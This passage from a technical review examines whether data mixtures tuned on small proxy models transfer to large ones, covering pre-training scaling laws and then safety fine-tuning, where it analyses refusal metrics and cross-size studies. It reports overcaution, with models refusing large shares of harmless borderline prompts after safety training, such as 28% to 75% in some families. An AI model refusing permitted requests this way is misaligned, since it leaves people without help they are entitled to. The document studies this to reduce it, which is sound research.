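Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the loss on the training data, gᵥ is the gradient of the validation loss, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is the benefit of moving in a direction that also lowers the validation loss. The second is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the square of the learning rate.

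Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by 3η − 100η² on dataset A and by 2η − 20η² on dataset B. With a learning rate of 0.01, the reductions are 0.020 for A and 0.018 for B, so A is better. With a rate of 0.015, they are 0.0225 and 0.0255, so B is better. When the rate is very small, the squared terms are negligible and A is always better, because its gradient agrees more closely with the gradient of the validation loss.

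Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxies with a very small learning rate. They compared 23 pre-training datasets that differed in domain mix, quality filters, deduplication and source collections. The proxies had 125 million parameters and the targets had 1 billion. The targets came from a different model family, and the researchers tuned their settings separately for each dataset. When the proxies were trained with a standard learning rate of 0.0003, many datasets ranked very differently on the proxies and on the targets. With a rate 30 to 300 times smaller (the paper gives both figures), the rank correlation rose above 0.95. The researchers also prove that sufficiently small rates preserve the order of datasets in very wide random-feature models, simple networks where training adjusts only the last layer.

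This remedy for pre-training takes little compute, but it may not work for refusals. A very small learning rate leaves the proxy barely trained. Loss still reflects the difference between two datasets, because it changes with even tiny shifts in token probabilities. But the number of refusals changes only when the model's answers change, and a barely trained proxy may answer every request as it did before training.

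### When the best mixture changes with size

Tuning the learning rate doesn't help if the large model needs a different mixture. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for such a difference by training small, medium and large models on a fixed mixture of mathematical text and general knowledge. Both losses fell as the models grew, but at different rates. Moving from the small model to the large one lowered the mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as moving from the small model to the medium one, and the knowledge loss 4.3 times as much. The medium model therefore achieved about 42% of the large model's gain in mathematics, but only about 23% of its gain in knowledge.

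Researchers have built several scaling laws, which are formulas that predict loss from the data mixture and the size of the model. A developer fits the law's constants to small runs, puts in the target model's size, and solves for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The form of the law determines whether the best mixture changes with model size.

#### Additive and joint laws

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, compare two forms. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, their additive law gives the loss on a chosen type of text as

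L = E + 1 / Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where hᵢ is the weight of domain i and the other letters are constants to be fitted. The weights appear only in the second term, while N and D appear only in the last two. A larger model has a lower loss on every mixture by the same amount, so the best mixture is the same at every size. This is rank invariance written as a formula.

In the joint law, A and B also depend on the weights:

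L = E + 1 / Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ + Aʰ/N^α + Bʰ/D^β

with Aʰ = (Σ Cᵢᴬhᵢ)^γᴬ, and Bʰ of the same form with its own constants. The mixture now affects how much a model gains from more parameters or more data, so the best weights can change with both.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 1.39% for the additive law and 1.30% for the joint one, but the additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains.

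Shukor and colleagues tested the mixtures on models that handle both text and images. The joint law implied that larger models should receive more plain text, and that documents with interleaved text and images should get less weight as the amount of training data grows. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the mixtures from both laws, and both sets of mixtures beat uniform weights, random weights and the weights used in earlier work. Changing the mixture with scale, as the joint law implied, brought almost no benefit over the additive law's fixed mixture, and they recommend the additive law as more practical.

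The choice of which loss to minimize had a clearer effect. A 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the training domains scored 32% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Another model of the same size, trained on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset used for aligning models, scored 37%. Both mixtures came from the additive law and the same small runs. Accurate loss predictions can therefore still lead to a worse model if the loss being minimized is poorly chosen.

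Fitting such a law also takes a lot of computation. The small language-model runs used about four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter run they were meant to guide. The method saves computation only when the target model is much larger, trains for much longer, or is one of several models that can use the same law.

#### The capacity-aware law

Li, Gu and Zhang start from the idea that a model has a limited capacity, which training divides among different kinds of content. From this they derive

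L = C + Σ Kᵢ / (qᵢ^αᵢ M^βᵢ)

M is the size of the model, qᵢ is the share of the training text that belongs to content type i, and the other letters are constants. The content types are hidden components, such as factual recall or reasoning, rather than the labelled domains. The researchers estimate the proportions of these components in each domain when they fit the law.

A simplified case shows how the best mixture shifts. Suppose there are two domains, each containing one type of content, with the same α. If r is the first domain's share, the loss is lowest when

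r / (1 − r) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/(1+α)) · M^((β₂−β₁)/(1+α))

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, M drops out and every size has the same best mixture. If β₁ is larger, the first domain's part of the loss shrinks faster as the model grows, so its best share falls. With invented values of α = 0.2 and a difference of 0.1 between the β's, a hundredfold increase in size moves an even split to about 40.5% for the first domain and 59.5% for the second. A small difference between exponents can therefore shift the best mixture noticeably over a large gap in size.

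The researchers applied the law to mid-training, a late stage of pre-training in which developers switch to smaller amounts of better data. Their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models used for fitting had between 590 million and 7 billion parameters, of which 12 to 150 million were active. The target model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. According to the fitted law, the best weight for knowledge data rises with model size, while the best weights for mathematics and code fall. Li, Gu and Zhang suggest that larger models absorb general knowledge more efficiently. However, they inferred this shift from the fitted formula and did not train many mixtures at every size to find the best one directly.

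On the target model, the resulting mixture had a weighted average score of 0.532 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.514 for a mixture optimised on small models and transferred unchanged. The gap was wider when the aim was to specialise in mathematics (0.497 against 0.448) and narrower for knowledge (0.565 against 0.551). A mixture from the laws of Shukor and colleagues reached 0.526 on the balanced benchmarks, so most of the gain did not depend on the new formula. The new method also put more of its small runs at the smallest and largest sizes and fewer in between, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting the best mixture vary with size.

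#### Competition for capacity

The laws above need runs at several sizes, because otherwise there is nothing from which to estimate the effect of size. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, propose one that can be fitted at a single size, with theory supplying the rest. They picture each domain as a long list of skills ordered from common to rare. Domains share the common skills, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the ones whose absence would cost it most, so giving one domain more weight takes room from the others. The loss on domain i is

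Lᵢ = cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

The first term is the loss from skills the model has no room for. It contains xᵢ, which measures how far down domain i's list the model gets. xᵢ depends on the model's size and on the whole mixture. The second term is the loss from skills the model has room for but has seen too rarely. It depends on Dhᵢ, the number of training tokens from domain i. Eᵢ is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data are.

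If only the first term existed, the best training mixture would match the mixture of text the developer wants the model to do well on. The second term shifts weight towards domains that are harder to learn. Adding parameters shrinks the first term and adding data shrinks the second, so the balance between them changes with scale, and so does the best mixture.

On the 64 large models that Liu and colleagues had trained for RegMix, the law's average error on held-out mixtures was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the additive law. It also needed far fewer constants for 17 domains, 85 rather than 595.

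Dai and Zheng then tested whether adjusting the mixture for model size lowers loss. They used runs at one small scale to calculate the best mixture for that scale and the mixture that the law predicted would be best at a larger scale. They then trained models at the larger scale on each mixture. The adjusted mixture gave a lower loss in both experiments, one going from 200 million parameters to 700 million and the other from 122 million to 1 billion.

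The second experiment also tested a mixture from the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted to many runs, including some at the target scale. It reached the same loss as the adjusted mixture. The new law therefore looks more efficient, since it needed only small runs. But the additive law recommends one mixture for all model sizes, so a fixed mixture did just as well when the runs used to fit it were large enough.

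The table sets out what each adjustment for size gained over a fixed mixture.

| Law | Sizes used for fitting | Largest target | Result compared with a fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint law (Shukor and colleagues), text and images | 106 to 932 million | 8 billion | About equal |
| Capacity-aware law (Li, Gu and Zhang) | 590 million to 7 billion in total | 55 billion in total | Benchmark score of 0.532 against 0.514 |
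| Capacity competition (Dai and Zheng), four domains | 200 million | 700 million | Lower loss |
| Capacity competition (Dai and Zheng), seven domains | 122 million | 1 billion | Lower loss than the small-scale mixture, equal to the additive law's |

The fixed mixtures were already good, and correcting them for model size improved them modestly. For pre-training, a mixture tuned on small models is therefore usually a sound starting point.

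### What these studies scored

In each case, the researchers had to train large models to find out whether the transfer had worked. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, argue that this is unavoidable. More proxy runs make the estimate for small models more precise, but they can't establish that it holds for a large one. A scaling law can't establish this either, because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the sizes used to fit it.

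König and colleagues also point out that most scaling laws predict pre-training loss, which is known to change smoothly with model size. Results for benchmark scores are more mixed. If a behaviour appears only above a certain size, experiments on smaller models can't measure it.

The successes described here all concern loss on ordinary text, bits per byte on correct answers, or accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. None of these studies fine-tuned a model to decline harmful requests and then counted how often it declined them, or how often it declined harmless ones.

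## What changes when refusals are scored instead of loss

A developer can run a regression-based search such as RegMix on refusal rates instead of loss, but refusals differ from loss in four ways. Refusal is scored as yes or no on text that the model generates. The loss on a refusal depends on its wording as well as on the decision to refuse. Lowering the violation rate tends to raise the false refusal rate, and vice versa. A model too small to follow instructions has no refusal behaviour to measure.

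### Yes-or-no outcomes

A developer computes loss from the probabilities the model assigns to each token of an existing text. To measure a refusal rate, the developer has the model respond to each prompt, and then a person, a keyword filter or another model classifies each response as a refusal or not.

Scoring refusals instead of loss can hide large changes in a model's probabilities and magnify small ones. Suppose a model always produces its most probable opening, and a certain prompt has only two possible openings, a refusal and an answer. A mixture that raises the probability of the refusal from 10% to 45% doesn't change the score, because the model still answers, but one that raises it from 45% to 55% makes the model refuse.

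Many responses are neither refusals nor answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted the responses of 13 models into six categories. About a third of the responses asked a clarifying question, twice as many as refused. A person's labels matched the automatic ones on only 72 of 105 responses, and most of the disagreements involved responses that offered a safe alternative.

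The choice of judge affects the measured rate of harmful compliance more than the measured rate of over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two judge models to assess 21 open-weight models. The judges agreed closely on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but much less on which responses to toxic prompts were harmful. A developer should therefore use the same judge for the proxy and the target, because a change of judge could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of model size.

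### Wording and tone

The loss on a refusal depends on its wording and tone as well as on the decision to refuse. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "That is illegal and could injure someone" both decline a request, but a model that has learned one phrasing may give the other a low probability. Refusals also differ in tone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify them by how they treat the person asking and warn that too much negative framing can make users feel shamed or provoked.

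The decision to refuse can account for only a small part of a refusal's total loss. If the first token of a 50-token refusal determines whether the model refuses, and training raises that token's probability from 50% to 99%, the average loss per token falls by only 0.014. The loss would fall just as much if each of the other 49 tokens became 1.4% more probable, which only requires the model to imitate the phrasing more closely.

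The wording of the safe responses used in training also changes how often a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, a safety share of 20%. They kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the form of the safe responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two sets of harmful requests and on the borderline prompts in XSTest, a public test set.

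| Safe responses used in training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then explanation | 2% on both sets | 39% |
| Refusal sentence only | 2–3% | 48% |
| Explanation, then refusal sentence | 2–4% | 60% |
| Explanation only | 2–6% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 4–5% | 80% |

The false refusal rate ranged from 20% to 61% at the same safety share. Repeated wording seems to be part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. A fixed opening is also easy to predict, so a mixture with repetitive refusals could have a low loss and a high false refusal rate.

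### Two error rates that pull against each other

A better pre-training mixture can lower the loss on every domain at once, as DoReMi's did. But safety training has an inherent trade-off, because learning to refuse one prompt makes a model more likely to refuse similar ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures this similarity by comparing the gradients that two prompts produce. The similarity between harmful and borderline prompts stayed high throughout safety training, and the models increasingly refused both. After training on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 general examples, the models wrongly refused more than 20% of borderline prompts.

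Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied harmfully with toxic ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model called Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, had rates of 0.8% and 0.16%. Models differ both in how readily they refuse and in how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and changing the share of safety data could affect either.

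### How the ranking can reverse

The following illustration is the author's own, with invented numbers. Suppose a model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses when the score is above a threshold t. The scores of borderline prompts have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). Those of harmful prompts follow N(d, 1), so a larger d means that the model separates the two kinds better. Raising the safety share s lowers the threshold:

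t = 2 − 10s

The threshold is therefore 1.5 at a safety share of 5% and 0.5 at 15%. If Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below x, the error rates are

false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t)

violation rate = Φ(t − d)

Let d be 1 for the small model and 3 for the large one.

| Model | Safety share | False refusal rate | Violation rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (d = 1) | 5% | 6.7% | 69.1% | 0.76 |
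| Small (d = 1) | 15% | 30.9% | 30.9% | **0.62** |
| Large (d = 3) | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% | **0.13** |
| Large (d = 3) | 15% | 30.9% | 0.6% | 0.31 |

The small model does better with 15% safety data and the large one with 5%. These are also the best of all possible shares, because the sum of the two error rates is lowest when the threshold is halfway between the two means, at t = d/2. Using 15% for the large model would raise its refusals of borderline prompts from 7% to 31% and lower its violations from 6.7% to 0.6%.

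The mixture with 15% safety data has the lowest violation rate at both model sizes, because a lower threshold for refusing always means fewer violations. Someone who measured only violations would conclude that the ranking of mixtures had transferred perfectly.

The reversal depends on several assumptions. The scores are normal with equal spread, the safety share moves only the threshold and does so equally at both sizes, and the two errors count equally. A larger model also differs only in giving harmful prompts higher scores. The order of the two shares would survive in any of these cases:

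- **Both models are on the same side of d = 2.** The two shares tie at exactly 2. Below that, 15% is better at both sizes, and above it, 5% is.
- **Violations count for much more.** If a violation is more than about four times as bad as a false refusal, 15% is better at both sizes.
- **The larger model improves on both kinds of prompt.** If its harmful prompts score 1 higher and its borderline prompts 1 lower, the halfway point stays at 0.5, and 15% remains the best share.

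If the whole improvement came from borderline prompts scoring 2 lower, the large model's best share would rise to 25%. The illustration therefore shows only that a ranking can reverse. Determining which way the best share moves as models grow requires evidence from real models of different sizes.

#### How well real models separate the prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the same two-distribution model to real refusals. They estimated d, which they write d′, from the fraction H of harmful requests that a model refuses and the fraction F of harmless ones:

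d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z is the inverse of Φ. For ten open-weight models tested on 850 prompts, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 3.02, almost exactly the range in the illustration. Within one family the gap was smaller. Llama-3.1-8B had a d′ of 1.79 and Llama-3.3-70B, which is about nine times as large but also a later version, had 2.29. Putting these values into the illustration gives best shares of about 11% and 8.5%. Using the smaller model's share on the larger one would raise the sum of the error rates by only 1.5 percentage points.

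However, model size did not reliably predict d′. A 4-billion-parameter model had a d′ of 2.11, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate another model's reasoning had the lowest value, 0.98. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of refusal, in which a model should decline because its source documents are contradictory or incomplete, and found that larger models were no better at it.

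Some evidence supports the assumption that a developer can move the threshold without changing d. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that all 13 of their models refused more readily when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering, while d′ changed much less. However, they varied instructions rather than training data, and the experiments of Kim and Kim suggest that training data can change both the threshold and d. Removing the refusal sentence raised d′, calculated with the formula above, from about 1.8 to between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on the set of harmful requests. If different safety examples change d, a search over the safety share alone will miss much of what matters.

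### How small the proxy can be

When d is zero, the two error rates sum to exactly 1 at every threshold, so every safety share looks equally good and the search can't choose between them. A proxy is therefore too small if it can't tell harmful prompts from borderline ones, or if it can't write a recognisable answer or refusal. RegMix's proxies, at about 1 million parameters, are useful for comparing losses but too small to hold a conversation.

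There seems to be no published minimum model size for refusals. The smallest models used to study them have roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, and training matters as well as size. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) compares a safety-trained model of 1.5 billion parameters, which refused every harmful prompt in the test, with a 7-billion-parameter model that had no instruction or safety training and did not refuse. The larger model's unsafe rate was 73%, but much of its output was degenerate text rather than real help, so comparing the two rates without reading the responses would mislead a developer.

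König and colleagues warn that proxies can't reveal behaviour that appears only in larger models. That warning applies here, but a developer can test for part of the problem with only two fine-tuning runs. Before starting a search, the developer could fine-tune the proxy once at the lowest plausible safety share and once at the highest. If the proxy's answers are coherent, d is clearly above zero, and the error rates differ between the two runs by more than chance, the proxy is large enough to give some information. The test doesn't show whether the proxy's best share suits the target.

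### How many prompts a comparison needs

A refusal rate measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. The table shows this error for a model that answers 96% of borderline prompts. The last column gives the approximate chance that a mixture with a true answer rate of 94% would score higher than one with 96%, if the developer tested each on its own set of n prompts.

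| Number of prompts | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 250 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | Under 0.01% |

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, too few to reliably separate mixtures that differ by two points. PHTest is large enough, with 3,269 automatically generated borderline prompts. Testing both mixtures on the same prompts also helps, because a prompt that is difficult for one model is often difficult for the other.

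The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. A model that samples its words at random may also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated a test of 100 adversarial prompts with five random seeds and found that the safety rate had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points across seeds.

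Training also adds noise that more prompts can't remove. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models several times on the same data and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points in benchmark accuracy. If refusal rates also had a standard deviation of 2 points between fine-tuning runs, the total standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.2 with 250 prompts, and still 2 with 4,000. Fitting a regression to many proxies averages out some of this noise, but only if the proxies cover the range of interest.

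How well a refusal test ranks mixtures depends on its noise relative to the differences between them. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score, and its noise as the relative standard deviation of scores over the last few saved versions of a model during training. The ratio of signal to noise on small models predicted how often their ranking of 25 pre-training datasets would hold at 1 billion parameters (R = 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone did. A developer could calculate a similar ratio for each refusal test before running a full search.

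### Continuous substitutes for refusal rates

A developer can also reduce noise by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a continuous score. A natural choice is the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying:

log P(refuse) − log P(comply)

The refusal score is zero when refusing and complying are equally likely, and it can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Researchers usually estimate it from the first token of the response. *Steering to Say No* (2026) compares the total probability of words like "Sorry" with that of all other tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses a short list of refusing words, such as "cannot", and another of complying words, such as "Sure". Neither score requires a full response or a judge.

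*Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. During fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this total reached about 10% for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. A count of refusals would probably have missed this increase.

There is good evidence from pre-training for scoring the probability a model gives to answers instead of its accuracy. Heineman and colleagues found that replacing accuracy with bits per byte improved the ranking of datasets on 90% of benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy on two programming tests was almost no help in predicting which data would be best for a larger model, while the probability they gave to correct answers predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests, and accuracy tended to predict better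 when the small model was close to the target's size.

A continuous refusal score that sums the probabilities of listed phrases favours short ones, because every extra token lowers a phrase's probability. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The list may also miss the phrases a model uses. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) scored a 3-billion-parameter model by the log-probability of "I can't", which was low even for prompts the model refused. A model trained on Kim and Kim's explanations may begin a refusal with "It is highly illegal", which neither of the word lists in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* would detect. The score is more reliable when every mixture draws on the same safety examples.

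*RAS* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal activity matches a pattern associated with refusing, instead of relying on phrases. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around safety training, averaging over 11 prompts instead of using one cut the standard deviation from 0.147 to 0.042, about as much as averaging any 11 independent measurements would. The measure would help with a search only if the mixtures' scores differed by more than the remaining noise.

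The difference between average scores also gives a developer no basis for choosing a safety share. In the two-distribution illustration, harmful prompts average d − t relative to the threshold and borderline prompts average −t, so the difference is d at every share. The developer needs the spread of the scores as well as their averages to work out how many prompts fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

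### Whether yes-or-no scores make gradual change look sudden

Researchers have had a similar dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is large enough. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the suddenness often comes from the metric. If a test gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, raising a model's chance of getting each token right from 80% to 90% to 99% raises its score from 11% to 35% to 90%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smooth underlying score crosses a threshold, and recommends looking for a continuous measure before calling an ability emergent.

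Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews evidence of sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures of a model's vocabulary at once. If refusals look sudden only because of the metric, a continuous score on a small proxy model can reveal the trend early, but if the model's internal processing changes at some size, a proxy below that size may show no trend.

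Even where the metric explains the jump, users still experience the yes-or-no outcome. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process gets either an answer or a refusal. *RAW* (2026) uses real chat logs to examine whether people continue a conversation after a refusal. In the largest group, 36,410 conversations with a version of GPT-4, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 13.4 percentage points, although in another group it raised the chance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the right metric depends on how usefulness changes with the measured quantity.

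Continuous scores based on log-probabilities can be a poor guide to how often a model refuses harmful requests. If the probability of refusing a request rises from 0.1% to 10%, the log-odds of refusal rise by 4.7, but the model still complies nine times out of ten. A rise from 40% to 60% adds only 0.8 to the log-odds but prevents about twice as many violations. One mixture could therefore have a better average score than another but a higher violation rate. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by using continuous scores only on the small models and judging the large ones by accuracy. A developer could do the same with safety data by fitting the regression to continuous scores on the small models and counting refusals on the large one.

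## How the right share of safety data shifts with model size

The most direct evidence that the best share of safety data depends on model size comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta fine-tuned models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on a range of mixtures of safety and helpfulness data, then plotted each model's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter one. The two rates were also harder to balance on the smaller model. Meta attributes this to the larger model's greater ability to tell harmful requests from borderline ones.

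A smaller model that needs more safety data to match a larger model's violation rate doesn't necessarily have a higher best share, because adding that much may cause too many false refusals. In the two-distribution illustration, the small model's best share was 15%. It would need 25% to match the violation rate that the large model reaches with 5%, and it would then refuse 69% of borderline prompts.

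Meta's next training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, gives better evidence that the best share itself changed with model size. The researchers ran several experiments to find the best ratio of harmful, borderline and helpfulness examples. Model size affected the results, so they used different safety mixes for different sizes.

A developer outside Meta can't use these findings to correct a safety share tuned on a small model. The paper doesn't give the proportions, so the smaller model may have needed a tenth more safety data or three times as much. "Safety data" may include borderline examples, in which case a reader can't tell which kind the smaller model needed more of. Meta reports no repeated training runs, and its safety tests are internal. The comparison covers only two sizes, neither of them below 8 billion parameters, where a developer would most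 like to search for a mixture using little compute.

No later public study seems to have filled this gap. *DataRx* and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, both from 2026, varied the safety share in several models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results can show how model families differ, but not how the best share changes with size.

### The same training data at several sizes

Some researchers have fine-tuned models of several sizes on one fixed mixture. This can show whether the same safety data makes a large model less likely to answer than a small one, which would suggest that the large model needs less of it. It can't show the best share for any of the models, because it tests only one share.

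In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pre-trained models from seven families on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests with refusals, a safety share of 10%. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family. It shows violation rates on the harmful requests in XSTest, and false refusal rates on XSTest's borderline prompts and on the hard subset of OR-Bench, a large collection of machine-written borderline prompts.

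| Family | Parameters | Violation rate | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2 → 7 billion | 10% → 2% | 26% → 29% | 32% → 36% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 → 9 billion | 17% → 4% | 11% → 15% | 29% → 36% |
| Llama 1 | 7 → 13 billion | 1% → 0% | 31% → 34% | 52% → 74% |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 70 billion | 2% → 0% | 26% → 36% | 26% → 54% |
| Falcon | 7 → 40 billion | 5% → 1% | 31% → 28% | 39% → 75% |
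| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 billion | 2% → 1% | 21% → 28% | 57% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 billion | 1% → 0% | 22% → 33% | 47% → 71% |

The larger model had fewer violations in every family. It also refused more harmless prompts in all seven families on OR-Bench and in six of the seven on XSTest. The same 200 refusals therefore pushed the larger models further towards refusing in general. The 70-billion-parameter models had violation rates of 1% or less, which left almost nothing for the safety data to improve, but they refused 28% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A smaller share of safety data would probably have suited them better.

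The sum of the two XSTest rates follows a similar pattern. It fell from 36 to 31 in one Gemma family as the models grew from 2 to 7 billion parameters, and from 28 to 19 in the other as they grew from 2 to 9 billion. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, it rose from 23 to 29 for Llama 3 and from 23 to 33 for Llama 3.1. For Llama 2, it fell from 28 at 7 billion parameters to 22 at 13 billion, then rose to 36 at 70 billion. One would expect this pattern if larger models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but a fixed 10% share of safety data eventually becomes too much for them.

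In the two-distribution illustration, a given safety share produces the same false refusal rate at both sizes. If it produces a higher rate in the larger model, as it usually did here, the larger model's best share is lower still. However, Si and colleagues report one result per model and evaluated the best-performing saved version from each run, so some of the differences between sizes may come from noise or unequal amounts of training.

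#### A study without the same trend

Kim and Kim also trained models of several sizes on the same data, with a 20% safety share, and found no such trend. The table shows their models' false refusal rates on XSTest for three forms of safe response.

| Model | Refusal sentence only | Refusal sentence, then explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60% | 53% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 56% | 32% |
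| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 53% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 63% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47% | 58% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 61% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 50% | 25% |

When the safety data used plain refusals, the closest match to the data Si and colleagues used, the larger Llama model again refused about 10 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the smaller one. But the larger Gemma model and the largest Qwen model refused fewer. When an explanation followed the refusal, the larger Llama model refused fewer harmless prompts than the smaller one.

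The two studies used different examples, shares of safety data and ways of identifying refusals, any of which could explain the disagreement. Another possible reason is that Kim and Kim's models refused far too often. When the training responses contained a refusal sentence, models of every size refused about half or more of the harmless prompts. Comparing sizes at such high refusal rates may reveal little about what happens near the best share.

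Violations varied more clearly with model size. With explanations alone, smaller models complied with more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, a public test set. The rate was 10% for Gemma-2-2B and 3% for Gemma-2-9B, 7% for the smallest Qwen model and 3% for the largest, and 6% for the smaller Llama model and 2% for the larger one.

In the *Discern Truth from Falsehood* experiments, which used a safety share of about 5%, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave unsafe responses to 28% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama-3-8B. The smaller Qwen model would presumably have needed more safety data to match the larger one, as in Meta's experiments. However, it was trained for three passes through the data and the others for four, which may explain part of the gap.

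Which of the two Qwen models had the higher false refusal rate depended on the test. On OR-Bench, the rate was 28% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger one. On PHTest, the rates were 25% and 20%. A developer who used only OR-Bench would conclude that the larger model had received far too much safety data, while one who used only PHTest would conclude that the same share had worked better on the larger model in every respect.

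These studies agree more about violations than about false refusals. With the same data, larger models comply with fewer harmful requests, at least until violations are too rare for the tests to show a difference. Whether larger models also refuse more harmless requests varies with the model family, the wording of the refusals and the test.

### Preference tuning with thousands of safety examples

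*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to make four released assistants safer. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each training example consisted of a harmful request, a safe response to prefer and an unsafe response to avoid. The researchers increased the number of examples and measured false refusals on OR-Bench.

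False refusal rates stayed roughly stable for three of the four models throughout the main experiment. The rate for Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four, began to climb steeply after about 2,000 examples and passed 20% near 4,000.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise in refusals, but only with much more data. After training on 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the prompts in the full OR-Bench set and 70% of those in the hard subset. Qwen2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000 examples. These longer runs included data from other sources, so they don't give an exact ratio between the amounts of data at which refusals rose in the two Llama models.

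The experiment didn't isolate model size, so size may not be why the large model seemed to need less safety data here too. The researchers trained the large models with ten times the learning rate and eight times the batch size of the small ones. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data, which offsets most of the increase in learning rate. Assuming equal passes through the data, learning rate multiplied by number of steps was only about 25% higher for the large models. Qwen2.5-72B had the same settings as Llama-3.1-70B and stayed stable, so the settings alone can't explain the jump.

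The training examples also differed between models, because each dataset contained only requests that the model had originally answered unsafely. The datasets ranged from 2,153 to 6,410 examples. All four models had already been through their developers' safety training, so they started with different tendencies to refuse.

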